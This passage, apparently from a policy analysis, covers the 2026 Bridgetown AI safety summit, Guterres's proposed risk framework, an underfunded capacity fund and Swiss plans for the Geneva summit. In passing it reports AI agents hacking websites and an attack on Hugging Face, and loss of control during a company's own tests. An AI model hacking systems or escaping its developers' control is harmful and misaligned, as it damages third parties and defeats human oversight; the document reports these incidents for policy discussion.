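Two weeks later, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, and Guterres opened the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, who had helped organise it, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that the incidents of AI models hacking into websites were the "backstory". He added that frontier models weren't the only source of risk, because AI can do harm wherever people deploy it without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions.

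One roundtable dealt with Guterres's proposal for a shared framework to manage AI risks, and the other with access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. The organisers left military uses of AI off the programme, although Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons. The organisers expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend.

Guterres's framework would cover common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that can't do these things alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to learn from each other's serious incidents and near misses. Gill said the framework is "not a treaty, it's not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. WAM (2026) reports that Guterres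 didn't want a one-size-fits-all model, so the framework would leave room for different national approaches.

In Bridgetown, Guterres called on member states to "begin discussions" on the framework. He also asked them to develop it over the next year, which would mean finishing by about November 2027. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the deadline depends on his successor. He said he would advise his successor to pay close attention to controlling AI.

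The second roundtable covered the ability to test AI as well as access to it. Gill said that high-income countries have about 500 cybersecurity incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. The day before the summit, the scientific panel published a brief on the value of testing AI in a country's own languages. A safeguard that works only in English protects few people in a country where most speak another language. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* quotes a panel member, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, as saying that models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles.

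Mottley was asked whether a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" for the laboratory's models. She said yes to both, and wanted the switch to be "a condition of the sale". Such a switch would protect Barbados from a faulty product it had bought, but it wouldn't stop an attack like the one in July by an agent running on servers abroad. Making the laboratory pay matters more for that kind of harm, and would require the rules on cross-border liability that governments had just promised in Paris.

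### A fund without donors

The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, in which the hosts urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors (the chips used for AI) to give every country a basic level of computing power.

The main source of money would be a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, with initial pledges of about $3 billion. According to Berliner Zeitung, the hosts' declaration contains no firm financial commitments and names no donors. The newspaper also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

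Guterres had asked for the same amount in New Delhi in February, calling it "a small price for AI diffusion that benefits all, including the businesses building AI", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. In Bridgetown he presented the fund as a way to help countries oversee AI, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. The fund could do both, because engineers who can test a health assistant can also help a clinic install it, and both jobs need chips. But even a large donation might pay for very little safety work.

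The sum is also small for what it is supposed to cover. If 100 countries shared $3 billion equally, each would get a single payment of $30 million, roughly a third of what Britain's AI Security Institute receives every year. That money would have to cover training, data and computing power as well as staff to test models.

### Brad Smith's two aims

In a video message, Microsoft president Brad Smith addressed both parts of the Bridgetown agenda. He said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" and that it needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South.

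These statements don't have to conflict, because the first can refer to the most capable new models and the second to tools that already exist. A clinic in Barbados can use a two-year-old model to draft letters without anyone training a more dangerous one. Smith's argument is also fair to people who would otherwise wait longest for the benefits.

The argument is less convincing given the money involved and local conditions. Microsoft earns revenue when AI spreads, and many companies use such revenue to help pay for the next generation of models. Gill's figures on incident teams suggest that faster diffusion would take AI to the countries least able to respond when something goes wrong. Guterres said in his opening speech, "Wider deployment requires stronger safeguards. Safety must travel with the technology."

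This is the implementation argument applied to whole countries, and it has the same weakness. Nothing agreed in Bridgetown requires a ministry that has bought an AI system but can't yet test it to wait before using it. Mottley wanted immediate investment in local infrastructure, data and training, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. If the money arrives late, ministries will probably switch the systems on without waiting for it.

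### The plan for Geneva

Switzerland has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme of the next summit in the series. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says the two priorities are to use AI to drive prosperity and progress for all, and to foster its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The office calls these priorities complementary and says they leave room for new developments. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the programme.

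The Swiss government published these priorities on 14 August, when the attack on Hugging Face was already public. The priorities mention safe use but not safe development, and loss of control during a company's own tests doesn't fit easily under "use". Gianotti could still include it in the programme.

The office had consulted civil society groups in May. In Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), participants ask for a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a timeline for each, reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. This would be cheap and would have been useful after Seoul, when outsiders had to work out for themselves which companies had published a framework. The participants also wanted the summit to make human rights its top priority and to cover present harms such as biometric surveillance, a concern that delegates had raised at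 Bletchley.

The Latin American participants complained about "summit proliferation", and the 2027 calendar is crowded. The Global Dialogue meets in May and the Geneva summit in June, Britain will raise AI at the G20, and Guterres's framework is due around November. A small foreign ministry might have one official to follow all of this. Switzerland has said it wants to avoid duplicating the UN's work, but it hasn't said which subjects it would leave to the UN.

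### Did the incidents bring safety back?

The evidence that they did is fairly strong for the Norwegian-Finnish call and the Paris Call. The Norwegian and Finnish leaders cited the incidents, and the promises in Paris match them closely: incident reports, tests for loss of control, and a way to shut a model down. Nine months earlier, governments had endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that didn't contain the word "risk". Gill pointed out that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with close to 50 a year before. That count is weaker evidence, because a leader could mention AI to praise it.

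The other possibility is that safety returned as one half of an agenda, with deployment as the other. That describes the UN and Swiss meetings better. Even a summit with "safety" in its name gave one of its two roundtables to access, and the Geneva priorities are split the same way. Safety and deployment were also paired before the incidents, when Guterres asked for his fund in February and the Global Dialogue covered both subjects in early July. The pairing probably reflects what most governments want. They can't make frontier models safer themselves, so they have little reason to support a framework that offers them only safety.

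But access doesn't explain the timing, or why leaders asked for independent tests before release, which would apply even to a model with no customers. The incidents seem to have added demands about frontier development to an agenda that already covered safe use. Those demands came mainly from medium-sized countries with little power over the leading developers, while the United States, which has that power, changed its position least.

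Safety received similar attention at the Bletchley summit, after the surprise of ChatGPT, but governments had moved on to investment and adoption by the Paris summit 15 months later. The Geneva summit will open 11 months after the attack on Hugging Face.
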